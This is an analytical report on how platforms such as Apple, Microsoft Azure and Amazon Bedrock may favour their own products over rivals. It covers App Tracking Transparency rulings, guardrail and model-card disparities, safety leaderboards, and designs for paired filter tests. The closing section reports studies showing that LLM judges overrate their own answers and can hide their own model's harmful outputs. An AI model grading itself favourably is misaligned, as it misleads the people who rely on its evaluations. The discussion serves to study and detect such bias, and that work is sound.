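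The newspaper also has to ask for consent a second time. France's competition authority found in *Decision 25-D-02 of 31 March 2025* (Autorité de la concurrence, 2025) that Apple's window leaves out information that privacy law requires, so publishers still need their own consent form. Refusing in either window stops the tracking, but a reader must agree in both to allow it.

### What Apple shows for its own adverts

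Apple does not use the App Tracking Transparency prompt for its own advertising. Until September 2021, it personalised adverts in the App Store by default, and users who objected had to turn the setting off. That setting was at the bottom of the iPhone's privacy menu, visible only after scrolling, while the setting for other companies' tracking was near the top.

Since then, Apple has asked for consent in a separate window when people open the App Store. The two windows differed in several ways before Apple agreed to change them in Germany, according to the Autorité and the technology blog Pixel Envy.

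| | Rival app that tracks across companies | Apple's own advertising |
|---|---|---|
| What the window calls it | Tracking | Personalised ads |
| Explanation | A short message from the publisher | A paragraph from Apple, starting with the benefits |
| Button to refuse | At the top | At the bottom |
| Times a user must agree | Two | One |

Apple justifies the difference with its definition of tracking, which is linking a user's data from one company's apps with another company's data. Apple says that it does not do this, and that it would show the ATT window if it did. It also says that it goes further than ATT requires, because it asks users about its own data, while other companies can use data from their own apps for adverts without showing the window. By this account, ATT applies equally to everyone, and Apple's advertising does not trigger it. Facebook benefits from the same definition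 when it combines data from its own apps.

The Autorité was not persuaded that tracking across companies is always riskier than one company combining its own data, and French privacy law requires consent for both kinds of data. Apple's data comes from accounts that identify a person with near certainty across several devices. It can include purchases inside other developers' apps, because those go through Apple's payment system. Apple counts this purchase data as its own, although its contracts describe Apple as a third party in the relationship between a developer and a user. Apple replied that only an app's own developer can target people by what they bought in that app, and that Apple uses only general categories of purchases.

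The Autorité also found that Apple enforced its rules unevenly. Apple's reviewers rejected an app even though its publisher said that it stored and used all personal data internally, which should have put the app outside Apple's definition of tracking. The Autorité concluded that Apple interpreted tracking more broadly for publishers than for itself. But developers told the advertising group Publicis that some apps ignored ATT without penalty, so careless reviewing may explain part of the unevenness.

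### Decisions in France, Italy and Germany

France's Autorité de la concurrence fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 for how it implemented App Tracking Transparency (ATT) between April 2021 and July 2023. The authority accepted ATT's aim, according to *Targeted advertising*, its summary of the decision. But it found that asking users for consent twice made other companies' apps needlessly complicated to use, that the rules made refusing tracking easier than agreeing to it, and that Apple treated itself better than it treated publishers.

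The unequal treatment was easiest to establish for the first five months. Between April and September 2021, Apple made other companies ask for consent but did not ask for it itself, although French law required both to ask. The French privacy regulator, CNIL, fined an Apple company €8 million in December 2022 for failing to obtain that consent. CNIL could compare Apple with everyone else because it applied a legal standard that Apple had not written. A public standard for harmful answers would allow a similar comparison between an AI host's own model and a rival's.

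CNIL had also suggested a small change to Apple's window. Adding a link to fuller information would allow the window to collect legally valid consent, so publishers would not need to ask twice. CNIL thought users would keep the same protection. The Autorité concluded that Apple had knowingly chosen not to make the change.

Apple has appealed. In April 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the advertising associations behind the complaint but had not yet ruled on the merits, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

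The Italian Competition Authority (2025) fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 over the privacy rules it imposes on outside developers. The authority found that Apple's own advertising division worked under more lenient conditions, according to JURIST's *Italy fines Apple $116 million for breach of competition law* (2025). Italy's data protection authority had determined that Apple could have protected privacy similarly well by less restrictive means. The competition authority ordered Apple to stop the conduct and report back within 90 days. Apple said it would appeal, according to TechCentral.ie's *Italy fines Apple nearly €100m over app privacy feature*.

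Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), focused more directly on self-preferencing. It objected in its preliminary assessment that ATT's strict requirements applied only to outside companies. It also concluded that the ATT window steered people towards refusing, while Apple's own window steered them towards agreeing.

That case ended in August 2026 with binding commitments, but no fine and no finding that Apple had broken the law. Under the terms reported in PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), Apple must remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking" from the ATT window, and make the wording and button order of the two windows more alike. Publishers get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data. They can also merge Apple's window with their own consent form, if the result meets privacy law, so that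 a reader answers only once.

An independent trustee will monitor Apple for seven years. Apple must make the changes within four months of receiving the decision, which is dated 13 August, so the deadline is mid-December 2026 or shortly afterwards. The commitments cover only Germany, but Apple will also change the window in other European countries, according to *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage nach Druck des deutschen Bundeskartellamts* (Rechsteiner, 2026). Poland and Romania had their own proceedings under way in August.

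Critics objected to the German outcome for opposite reasons. ZAW, an advertising trade body that helped bring the complaint, argued in *Apple must amend ATTF rules found to be in breach of antitrust* (2026) that the commitments did not go far enough. Reuter (2026) argued in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* that the authority had weakened a useful warning.

The French case partly supports Reuter's objection. CNIL had praised the mention of tracking as "essential information" about how much data an app might collect, but the Bundeskartellamt had Apple remove the word "tracking" because publishers considered it alarming. Apple could also have made the windows more equal by putting an equally blunt warning in its own, which would have preserved the protection for users.

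### Effects on consent and revenue

Publishers told the French investigators that between 65% and 83% of users agreed to the use of their data in the publishers' own consent forms. Only 35% to 47% agreed in the ATT window in 2022. At the Daily Mail, the availability of Apple's advertising identifier fell from 68% to 33% in May and June 2021. PPC Land reports that the industry average rate of agreement in the ATT window was 38% in early 2026.

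Fewer users agreed in Apple's own window, about 20% by Apple's estimate. Even if the ATT figures count only people who had already agreed in a publisher's form, between 23% and 39% of all users agreed to both of a publisher's requests, which is still a larger share than agreed to Apple's single request.

This makes it harder to argue that gentler wording gave Apple an advantage. However, people may agree more readily when a newspaper they read asks than when an app store does, so Apple's rate might have been even lower with the ATT wording. The figure also weakens Apple's justification for treating its own data differently, as the Autorité argued, because people seem at least as wary of Apple using that data as of tracking across companies.

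France's competition authority found that Apple's App Tracking Transparency (ATT) rule hurt smaller publishers most, because they depend on data from other companies. Apple, Google and Meta have plenty of their own. The rule therefore favoured several large companies, and comparing only Apple with Meta could miss most of the harm.

Apple also had a possible motive outside advertising. It often takes a commission when people pay for an app but generally gets nothing from the adverts inside it, so it could gain if ATT pushed developers to charge users instead. PPC Land describes a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler that found hardly any such shift. ATT raised the chance that an App Store app charged an upfront price by 0.071 percentage points relative to apps on Google's store, or about 7 apps in 10,000. This is good evidence against Apple having profited in this way, but it does not show whether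 advertisers moved their spending to Apple.

### The parental-control apps

Before ATT restricted what rival apps could do, Apple had removed some rivals' apps entirely in a dispute over screen-time tools. In September 2018, it added Screen Time to the iPhone, a free tool that lets people limit their own or their children's phone use. The New York Times reported in April 2019 that over the previous year Apple had removed or restricted at least 11 of the 17 most downloaded screen-time and parental-control apps.

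Apple replied that several of the apps used mobile device management (MDM), a technology that employers use to control work phones. MDM can give an app's maker access to a child's location, email accounts and browsing history. Apple said it had given the developers 30 days to change their apps and had begun looking into this use of MDM in early 2017, well before it launched Screen Time.

The danger was real, but Apple had for years approved apps that worked this way. In June 2019, about five weeks after the Times report, it changed its rules to let parental-control apps use MDM in limited cases, provided they did not sell or share users' data. In 2021, it gave outside developers access to some of Screen Time's controls, which reduced their need for MDM.

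Kaspersky, a Russian security company with a parental-control app, complained about Apple to Russia's competition authority. The authority ruled in 2020 that Apple had abused its dominant position, and fined it about $12 million in 2021. Apple disagreed with the ruling.

### Separating safety from competition

Apple may have both removed the apps because MDM exposed children's data and welcomed the extra attention for Screen Time. Evidence for one motive does not rule out the other, so a more useful question is whether Apple would have removed them if it had no competing product.

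Apple enforced the rule around the time it launched Screen Time. The timing looks suspicious, but it is weak evidence on its own, because building the tool may also have made Apple's staff more aware of what MDM could do.

A better test would compare parental-control apps with apps that used MDM but did not compete with Screen Time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 20 apps in each group and all exposed the same amount of personal data. If Apple removed 15 of the parental-control apps and 3 of the others, security could hardly explain the difference. If it removed 15 from each group, it would appear to have applied the rule evenly, although it could still have chosen that rule because of its effect on competitors.

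It also matters whether the company knew of a milder solution. The 2019 rule change allowed the technology but banned the sale of the data. If Apple could have made that change a year earlier, security does not explain why it removed the apps first. In the ATT case, CNIL proposed a milder design in 2022, and the Autorité treated Apple's failure to adopt it as evidence that the burden on publishers was unnecessary. Apple argued that a simple, standard window protects people better. This is plausible, because a longer window gives publishers more room to persuade readers to agree.

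French investigators also asked Apple for internal documents supporting its decision to place its own advertising setting last in the privacy menu, but Apple did not respond. This does not prove a competitive motive, but it left Apple with no evidence beyond its own assertion that the placement made no difference.

An AI host that suspended a rival's model over a security flaw could provide some of this evidence itself. It could publish the test the rival's model failed, run the same test on its own model, and offer the rival any fix it had used.

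### Apple's rule on sending data to other companies' AI

In November 2025, Apple extended its privacy rules for apps to cover AI explicitly. An app must now tell users where it will share their personal data with other companies, including other companies' AI, and get explicit permission first.

A diary app that sends entries to Claude for a summary would have to ask the user's permission. If it used the model that Apple builds into recent iPhones, the entries would stay on the phone and the rule would not apply. This improves privacy, but it also makes Apple's model more convenient for developers than a rival's cloud service. Any other model that runs entirely on the phone has the same advantage.

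Apple's own AI features mostly fall outside the rule, which covers apps that developers submit to the store. Siri, Apple's voice assistant, is part of the iPhone's operating system. Even if the rule covered Siri, Apple would not need permission to send a question to its own servers, because no other company would receive the data. In January 2026, Apple announced that its next models would build on Google's Gemini and said they would run on its devices and its private cloud system.

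Siri can also pass questions to ChatGPT, and doing so sends data to another company. By default, Siri asks the user first, so here Apple does roughly what it requires of others.

Apple applies this rule, like ATT, only when data passes between companies. OpenAI's ChatGPT app sends data to OpenAI, so it does not need permission under this rule for that either. The rule mainly burdens smaller developers that use another company's model. Apple would be lenient by its own standard if its features sent personal data to an outside model without permission while its reviewers rejected other apps for doing so.

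### xAI's complaint about ChatGPT

X and xAI, the companies behind Grok, sued Apple and OpenAI in a US federal court in August 2025. According to JURIST, they alleged that Apple's exclusive integration of ChatGPT broke competition law. They also accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT in the App Store and holding back Grok. The complaint concerns Grok's visibility, not whether Apple enforced its content rules against the Grok app.

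Apple said that its store was fair and free of bias, and that it used objective criteria to choose which apps to feature. It also denied that its agreement with OpenAI was exclusive. In autumn 2025, the judge refused to dismiss the case, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Apple has a commercial reason to favour ChatGPT, a partner's product that makes the iPhone more useful, much as Amazon has a reason to favour Claude. Apple does not own ChatGPT, so favouring it would not strictly be self-preferencing.

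There is little public evidence of bias in the App Store's rankings. DeepSeek's chatbot reached the top of the US download chart in January 2025, after Apple had added ChatGPT to the iPhone, so the partnership did not stop every rival from overtaking ChatGPT. Apple could still have been biased against Grok, or in its hand-picked lists of recommended apps. Apple's download records would show whether Grok ranked lower in the charts than other apps with similar numbers of recent downloads. To assess the hand-picked lists, the court would need to know which apps Apple's editors considered and why they left Grok out.

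## Guardrails and safety warnings on clouds that sell their own and rivals' models

xAI also sells Grok to businesses through Azure, where Microsoft decides which filters run on the model and what warnings customers see before they choose it. Microsoft makes the same decisions about its own MAI models. It publishes many of the rules it follows, and Amazon publishes some of those for Bedrock, so an outsider can check whether the rules themselves favour the host.

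### Written rules on Azure and Amazon Bedrock

Microsoft's rules depend on who sells a model, not on who built it. Its "sold by Azure" group contains its own MAI models, OpenAI's models and selected models from its competitors xAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Mistral, but not Claude.

The table compares the rules for that group and for Claude with those on Bedrock. Dates come from the companies' documentation, where it is dated. No entry concerns Google, so the table doesn't show how Google treats Gemini and Claude.

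| | Azure: MAI, OpenAI, Grok and others sold by Azure | Azure: Claude | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default filters | Microsoft's default guardrail, except on audio models (June 2026) | Anthropic's own safety systems (2026) | No Bedrock guardrail until the customer sets one up (April 2026) |
| Who may switch them off | Customers that Microsoft approves (June 2026) | No option described (2026) | The customer's administrators (April 2026) |
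| Who monitors abuse | Microsoft (October 2025) | Anthropic (July 2026) | Amazon, with automated checks (undated) |
| Who tests before listing | Microsoft (undated) | Not Microsoft (undated) | No rule given (undated) |
| Whose terms apply | Microsoft's, plus the maker's for some models (undated) | Anthropic's (April 2026) | Each maker's, plus Amazon's use policy (undated) |

Amazon leaves most of the filtering to its customers. Its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells filters that a customer's security team can configure and impose on every model its staff use, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026). AWS says customers can also apply these filters to models that run elsewhere, such as OpenAI's and Google's. Because the customer chooses the settings, Amazon has little opportunity to put a looser filter on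 its own Nova models than on Anthropic's Claude. AWS claims that the filters help block up to 88% of harmful content, but a single figure for all models can't show whether the filters work equally well on each.

Amazon has more discretion over misuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says Amazon may run automated checks for breaches of its own terms or those of the model's maker. According to AWS, each maker writes the use policy for its own models, including Amazon for models such as Nova. If Amazon's policy allowed something that Anthropic's forbade, AWS could enforce both as written and still be more lenient with Nova's users.

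### How evenly Microsoft's rules apply

Microsoft puts a default guardrail on every model sold by Azure except audio models. The guardrail checks for harmful content and for attempts to trick the model into ignoring its rules. Microsoft's own text models therefore start with the same filter as Grok and OpenAI's models. Claude is outside this system, and Microsoft says it has not evaluated Anthropic's models. On paper, Microsoft filters and tests its own models at least as heavily as its rivals' models.

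Claude still has safeguards, but Anthropic runs them. Even when Claude runs on Azure's machines, Anthropic operates the service and reviews content that its safety systems flag, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Claude Fable 5 has extra filters for requests that could serve a harmless or a dangerous purpose. Microsoft notes that Anthropic alone decides who may use the more restricted Claude Mythos 5.

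This arrangement may reduce Anthropic's sales. InfoQ (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a big Dutch bank, bars its staff from using Claude through Azure because of how the service handles data. Microsoft imposes fewer rules on Claude than on its own models, but it doesn't give some cautious customers the assurance they want.

Microsoft lists conditions for some of the rival models it sells (Grok, Llama, Mistral's models and Black Forest Labs' image generators) that it doesn't apply to its own. For example, customers of Black Forest Labs must filter or review images for unlawful content and must not upload pictures of people without their consent. These conditions are weak evidence that Microsoft is stricter with its rivals, because they mostly protect the makers, and three of the four makers have the right to enforce them. Users of Microsoft's own MAI models must still follow its general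 code of conduct.

A cloud can put every model under one default system and still filter them differently. For two of Meta's Llama 3.2 models, Microsoft filtered text but not pictures. For OpenAI's image generators, it listed extra checks, including some for pictures of public figures and deceptive images of political candidates. Microsoft's own image generators do not appear in that list. Microsoft may well apply the same checks to them, and a tester could find out by asking each generator for the same picture of a politician.

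It is also unclear how easily customers can turn the filters off. According to one Microsoft page, all customers can adjust the filters' sensitivity but need approval to switch them off. Microsoft considers requests only from customers that work with a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. Yet Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes a simple off switch for some deployments. That guide covers an older version of the Foundry website, which may explain the conflict. The approval rule also means Microsoft could be more lenient with its own models by approving requests for MAI more readily than requests for Grok. An outsider would need the approval rate for each model to detect this.

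Microsoft alone monitors misuse of the models it sells, and authorised employees can read what its software flags. Microsoft does not share this material with OpenAI or the other makers. That protects customers' privacy, but it also means xAI cannot check whether Microsoft suspends Grok users for conduct it tolerates from users of its own MAI models.

Amazon may be starting to let model makers see what customers type into Bedrock. Securosis, a security research firm, accused AWS of breaking its promise that makers would never see this. Such access would reduce customers' privacy somewhat, but it would also let makers police their own models and notice if the host treats the models' users unfairly.

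### Safety information in the model cards

Microsoft publishes a model card for each model in its catalogue, and the one for xAI's Grok 4.20 is unusually blunt. *grok-4-20-reasoning* reports that Microsoft's tests found the model "less safe than other models evaluated and offered through Azure Direct", Microsoft's name for the models it sells itself. Grok was more likely to produce hateful, sexual or violent content, or to glorify self-harm. It was also easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring its safety rules.

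Microsoft requires customers who use Grok to apply its content filter and to give the model a standing safety instruction. It warns that these measures "will probably not mitigate all the risks". Microsoft's *grok-4.3* repeats the warning and the requirements almost word for word for a later version of the model.

Microsoft disclosed much less about its own image generator. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2* (2026), a catalogue entry from May, has only "The provider has not supplied this information" under "Safety evaluations", although Microsoft is the provider. The fields for known limitations and acceptable use are also blank, though the entry names some general risks of image generators, such as gore and nudity. Microsoft did include the results of a quality test, in which human raters gave the model an overall score of 1190, compared with 1093 for its predecessor.

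Microsoft had tested the model's safety. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), a separate document from March, describes several rounds of attacks by the company's red team, which looks for a model's weaknesses before others find them. The team covered eight categories of harm and reported each weakness to the developers, who tried to fix it before the next round. Microsoft says that by the end the team was finding far fewer problems, and that most of those left took moderate or high effort to reproduce. The document does not give the number of problems or the share of attacks that succeeded, so a customer cannot compare the result with any other model's.

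These tests focused on safeguards in Microsoft's own products, such as a public website for trying out its models. Microsoft wrote that it would update the documentation if it released the model in another form, such as a service for programmers. The Azure entry lists a release date of 2 April, but its safety field was still blank in May.

Microsoft's other model cards also vary in the safety information they include. The *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers readers to a technical paper for that text model's safety results. The main text of *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro* (2026) and *MAI-Image-2.6* (2026) has no safety section, though the Grok 4.3 entry, which has the same layout, does. Microsoft may have published safety results for these two image models elsewhere, as it did for MAI-Image-2.

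| Model | Maker | Output | Date of card or version | Safety results on the card | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | Text | Undated | Less safe than other models sold by Azure | Yes |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | Text | Undated | Less safe than other models sold by Azure | Yes |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | Text | Undated | In a separate paper | No |
| MAI-Image-2 | Microsoft | Images | May 2026 | Blank | No |
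| MAI-Image-2.5-Pro | Microsoft | Images | June 2026 | No section | No |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | Images | July 2026 | No section | No |

A customer who reads only these pages will learn that Grok is risky but will learn almost nothing about how safe Microsoft's own models are. That gives Microsoft an advantage, whether or not it intended one. But six models are far too few to show a pattern in such a large catalogue. Both rival models also come from xAI, so Microsoft may be harder on rivals in general, or Grok may be less safe than most models.

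The models are also hard to compare because three of Microsoft's four make images, while both Grok models write text. A test that tries to talk a chatbot into giving harmful instructions does not transfer directly to an image generator. MAI-Thinking-1 is the fairest match for Grok. Microsoft published safety results for MAI-Thinking-1 but left them off its model card, although it included Grok's results on Grok's card.

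Cards for other rivals' image generators would make a better comparison. If OpenAI's and Black Forest Labs' generators also had blank safety fields, Microsoft would probably just be careless about paperwork for image models. If only Microsoft's were blank, it would be exempting itself from a disclosure standard it applies to others. Cards for DeepSeek's and Mistral's text models would show whether Microsoft publishes bad results for rivals other than xAI.

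### The delayed launch of Grok 4

Microsoft sells Grok despite these warnings, but in 2025 it temporarily held back one version. It had moved quickly with earlier rival models. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, sped up the testing and launch of DeepSeek's R1 on Azure. He then pushed to have Grok 3 ready for the company's developer conference in May, according to *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (Çıtak, 2025), a summary of reporting by The Verge. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, appeared with Nadella at the conference, and Microsoft offered Grok 3 free for two weeks.

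In July, the Grok chatbot posted messages on X praising Hitler. xAI introduced Grok 4 a few days later. Microsoft's red team tested the new model throughout July, and one unnamed source called some of the team's first reports "very ugly". By early August, Microsoft was preparing a private preview for a small number of customers instead of a general launch.

Microsoft opened Grok 4 to all Azure customers later in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. In its announcement, Microsoft said it had spent the previous month working with xAI on safety and that its content filter would be on by default. It also told customers that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model".

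Safety is a more convincing explanation for the delay than rivalry. Microsoft did have reasons to resist xAI. It had a large financial interest in OpenAI, whose new models it usually put on Azure the day they came out, and Musk was suing OpenAI and had named Microsoft as a defendant. But Microsoft already had these reasons in May, when it hurried to list Grok 3. Between May and August, Grok praised Hitler in public and did badly in Microsoft's own tests. Rivalry may also have played a part, because Grok 4 was a stronger model than Grok 3 and so a more serious competitor.

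Microsoft's later decisions fit this explanation too. It has kept selling new versions of Grok that scored as less safe than other models in its own tests. A company that mainly wanted to keep xAI out could have cited those results as a reason to refuse the new versions.

However, Microsoft could have had a real safety concern about Grok 4 and still have applied a double standard, if it launched an OpenAI model on time despite equally bad red-team results. To rule that out, an investigator would need the red-team reports for the OpenAI models that Microsoft launched around the same time, and Microsoft has not even published the ones for Grok 4. The public account of the Grok 4 reports comes from an unnamed source, and Microsoft would not comment on the record. The case also involved no MAI model, so it cannot show whether Microsoft would delay one of its own.

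A safety rule can also raise a rival's price. Microsoft's launch price for Grok 4, including the content filter, was $5.50 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $27.50 per million of output. If Microsoft charged customers for filtering Grok but absorbed the cost for its own MAI models, a rule that looked neutral would give it a price advantage. The launch price doesn't show whether Microsoft does this, because it did not list the filter's cost separately.

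### A paired test of the filters

Outsiders could learn much more by sending the same harmful requests to a host's own model and to a rival's, using a new customer's default settings. On Azure, they would also need to query each model directly rather than through an agent (software that uses a model to carry out tasks), because an agent's guardrail replaces the model's.

Each request can end in several ways. The filter may block it before the model sees it, or the model may refuse to answer. If the model does give a harmful answer, the filter may catch it or let it through to the user. The testers have to record which of these happened, because a model that refuses almost everything can make a loose filter look strict. Here are invented results for 1,200 requests:

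| | Host's own model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks the request | 600 | 600 |
| Model refuses | 540 | 480 |
| Filter blocks a harmful answer | 36 | 96 |
| Harmful answer reaches the user | 24 | 24 |

With each model, 2% of requests produce a harmful answer that reaches the user. But the filter caught 96 of the 120 harmful answers from the rival's model (80%) and only 36 of the 60 from the host's (60%). The host could reasonably reply that its model refuses more often, so its users face no greater risk. It might also say that the harmful answers its model does give are subtler and harder to catch.

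Testers could check the second claim on Azure, because Microsoft also sells its content filter as a separate service. They could take every harmful answer that reached a user and run it through that service at the default setting. If the separate filter blocked many of MAI's answers but few of Grok's, the filter on MAI was probably looser than the standard one. If it let through most of both models' answers, the answers were hard to catch.

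The size of the test depends on how small a difference the testers want to detect. Suppose the miss rate, the share of requests that end with a harmful answer reaching the user, is 2% for one model and 4% for the other. The usual formula gives the number of requests needed per model:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the models are equally safe. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Telling 2% from 3% would take about 3,800 requests per model, because a smaller difference is easier to mistake for chance.

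The formula treats the two sets of requests as unrelated. Sending the same requests to both models usually means fewer are needed, because a request that gets past one model is more likely to get past the other. In the best case, where every request that gets past the safer model also gets past the other, about 400 would be enough.

Judging the filter on its own takes many more requests. To distinguish a filter that misses 2% of harmful answers from one that misses 4%, the testers need about 1,140 harmful answers from each model, including the ones the filter blocks. If only one request in ten produces a harmful answer, they need to send each model about 11,400 requests.

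The testers should also send harmless requests that look dangerous. AWS's examples are police analysts reviewing threats and health workers processing notes about patients in crisis. A host that blocked such requests more often on a rival's model would make that model less useful without making anyone safer. In a test that used only harmful requests, the extra blocking would look like good protection.

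The host still controls some of what testers need. When Azure's filter blocks an answer, testers can't read it, so they can't tell whether the filter was right. Microsoft has a setting that labels harmful content without blocking it, which would let testers see both the answer and the filter's decision. But using it probably counts as turning the filter partly off, which would require approval from Microsoft, the company they are testing.

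Contracts can also restrict outside testing. Mistral's terms on Azure forbid customers to bypass its moderation or carry out "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing". A researcher who tried to jailbreak a Mistral model could therefore breach the contract, even if they were checking whether Microsoft was treating Mistral fairly.

People who do not know which model wrote each answer should grade at least a sample of the results, because Microsoft's automatic grader runs on an OpenAI model. Comparing MAI with Grok would be simplest, since Microsoft's guardrail covers both. Customers could learn which service was safer by comparing MAI with Claude, but not whether Microsoft was lenient with its own models.

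### Cloud services under the Digital Markets Act

The European Commission has now brought the two largest clouds under the DMA. It opened three investigations on 18 November 2025 (European Commission, *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Two examined whether AWS and Azure should be designated as gatekeepers even though they did not meet the law's size thresholds. One threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, but individual users are hard to count because cloud companies sell mostly to businesses (Kirkwood, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud*, 2026).

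In June 2026, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement" (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). This was part of its case for regulating the two companies. If customers choose a cloud partly for its AI models, a host that treats those models unfairly can influence the much larger cloud purchase.

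On 8 December 2026, the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as gatekeepers, giving them six months to comply. They are the first cloud services to be designated, according to the Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. Google's cloud business, which has about 14% of the world market compared with 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure, was not designated. It has the same conflict of interest, though, when it sells Gemini beside Claude.

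Designation alone will not require Microsoft or Amazon to filter all models equally, because Article 6(5) does not cover filters. Even a biased order of models in Azure's catalogue might fall outside the ban, because the DMA defines ranking in terms of marketplaces, social networks, video-sharing services, virtual assistants and search engines, and does not mention cloud computing. The Commission might first have to show that the catalogue was a marketplace in its own right. Kirkwood notes that few of the law's articles were written with cloud services in mind.

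The duties that clearly apply require gatekeepers to let users switch between software services and take their data elsewhere. This could indirectly restrain a biased host, because a customer who found that Azure blocked too many of Grok's harmless answers could more easily move to another supplier. It would do less to prevent leniency toward the host's own model, because customers may not notice that a filter is too loose, and some would prefer a loose one.

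The Commission's third investigation, into whether the DMA's current rules work for cloud services, is still open. If the Commission decides they don't, it could seek a duty of equal treatment that covers filters, safety warnings and suspensions. This duty would be much easier to enforce if hosts also had to give approved researchers a sample of the answers their filters had blocked, each labelled with the model that produced it.

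## Safety evaluations by a company with its own model in the comparison

A company can publish only accurate results and still make its own model look safer than a rival's. It can choose a test on which its model does well, use a grader that favors its model, or withhold bad results. Microsoft could do any of these, because it ranks models by safety for Azure's customers and sells models of its own.

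### Azure's safety leaderboard

In June 2025, Microsoft added safety to the quality, cost and speed rankings of models in its Azure catalogue. Sarah Bird, Microsoft's head of responsible AI, said customers would be able to "just directly shop and understand" the models (Verdict, 2025). Microsoft was presenting itself as an "agnostic platform" at the time, although it had invested about $14 billion in OpenAI.

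The ranking uses HarmBench, a public set of requests for harmful help in areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and harassment. Microsoft's launch announcement, *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025), sorts the requests into standard harmful behaviours, contextual ones (where the request comes with background text) and copyright violations. Microsoft calculates each model's attack success rate on each group, combines the results into one score, and ranks the model with the lowest score first.

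The way the groups are combined can decide which model wins. Here are invented results for 400 requests:

| | Host's own model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to 200 standard requests | 4 (2%) | 12 (6%) |
| Harmful answers to 100 contextual requests | 12 (12%) | 8 (8%) |
| Harmful answers to 100 copyright requests | 4 (4%) | 2 (2%) |
| Attack success rate over all 400 requests | 5.0% | 5.5% |
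| Average of the three groups' rates | 6.0% | 5.3% |

The host's model ranks as safer if the company pools all the requests, and the rival's ranks as safer if the company averages the group scores. Both methods are defensible. Microsoft gives no weights in its launch announcement or its later description of the method, so customers can't tell how much the weights affect the ranking.

By April 2026, Microsoft was sending HarmBench's requests directly to the models, with Azure's filters off and no jailbreaks. Turning the filters off is a good choice for comparing models because it shows how often each model would give a harmful answer on its own.

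Leaving out jailbreaks is harder to defend in a safety test, because people who want harmful help will often try them. But the omission probably doesn't favour Microsoft over xAI. Microsoft warns on Grok's model cards that Grok is easier to jailbreak than other models, and a test without jailbreaks doesn't measure that weakness.

Microsoft also publishes separate rankings on two other tests. ToxiGen measures how well a model recognises hate speech about 13 minority groups, but a model that recognises hate speech well could still write it on request. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark measures how much a model knows about dangerous areas of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A higher score counts as worse, so a model could do well by knowing little. That would give a company with a weak model a reason to emphasise the test and a company with a strong one a reason to leave it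 out.

Microsoft admits many of these problems. It says that no single public test covers all of safety, that some tests no longer separate good models from better ones, and that the results can overestimate or underestimate how safe a model is in real use. Another problem is that any developer can train a model on HarmBench's published requests. The team that builds Microsoft's MAI models would have an advantage over xAI in doing this only if it learned before xAI that Microsoft was about to change the test.

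Microsoft also chooses which models to rank. It includes only text models, so MAI-Thinking-1 qualifies but Microsoft's image generators do not. It gives priority to models sold directly by Azure. Claude has lower priority because Anthropic sells it, so a Microsoft model could rank first without being the safest text model in the catalogue. Microsoft does not name the ranked models in its description of the method.

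### How a grader can favour its own model

Testing a model can produce thousands of answers, more than people can easily read, so companies often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the answers. Judge self-preference is the gap between the score a judge gives its own answers and the score it gives other models' answers that people rate as equally good.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, illustrate this with an invented judge that scores answers as follows:

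judge's score = 0.8 × human score + 0.25 × (1 if the judge wrote the answer, 0 if not)

If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other model's 0.40. Its self-preference is 0.25.

Without the human scores, the judge's scores would be misleading. Suppose people rate the judge's own answer 0.4 and the other model's 0.7. The judge scores them 0.57 and 0.56, so its bias hides how much worse its own answer is. If the human ratings were reversed, the judge would score its own answer 0.81 and the other 0.32. Roughly half of that gap would come from quality and half from bias.

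In a safety test, self-preference would mostly appear as missed failures. Suppose two models each give 80 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, and one of them also judges the answers. If it misses 20 of its own harmful answers and 8 of its rival's, its measured attack success rate is 6.0% and the rival's is 7.2%. The company running the test could publish both numbers in good faith and wrongly conclude that its own model was safer.

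### Experiments on judge self-preference

Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that the better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it tended to favour that text. Wataoka and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation the same year, that models acting as judges prefer text they find easy to predict. Some early tests could not separate favouritism from merit, because a model that writes better answers should prefer them.

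Spiliopoulou and colleagues, who worked at Amazon's cloud business, used human ratings to test whether models overrate their own answers. Three people rated each of 5,364 answers from nine models, and the same models then graded all the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified, and did the same for answers from their developers' other models. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, scored its own answers too low.

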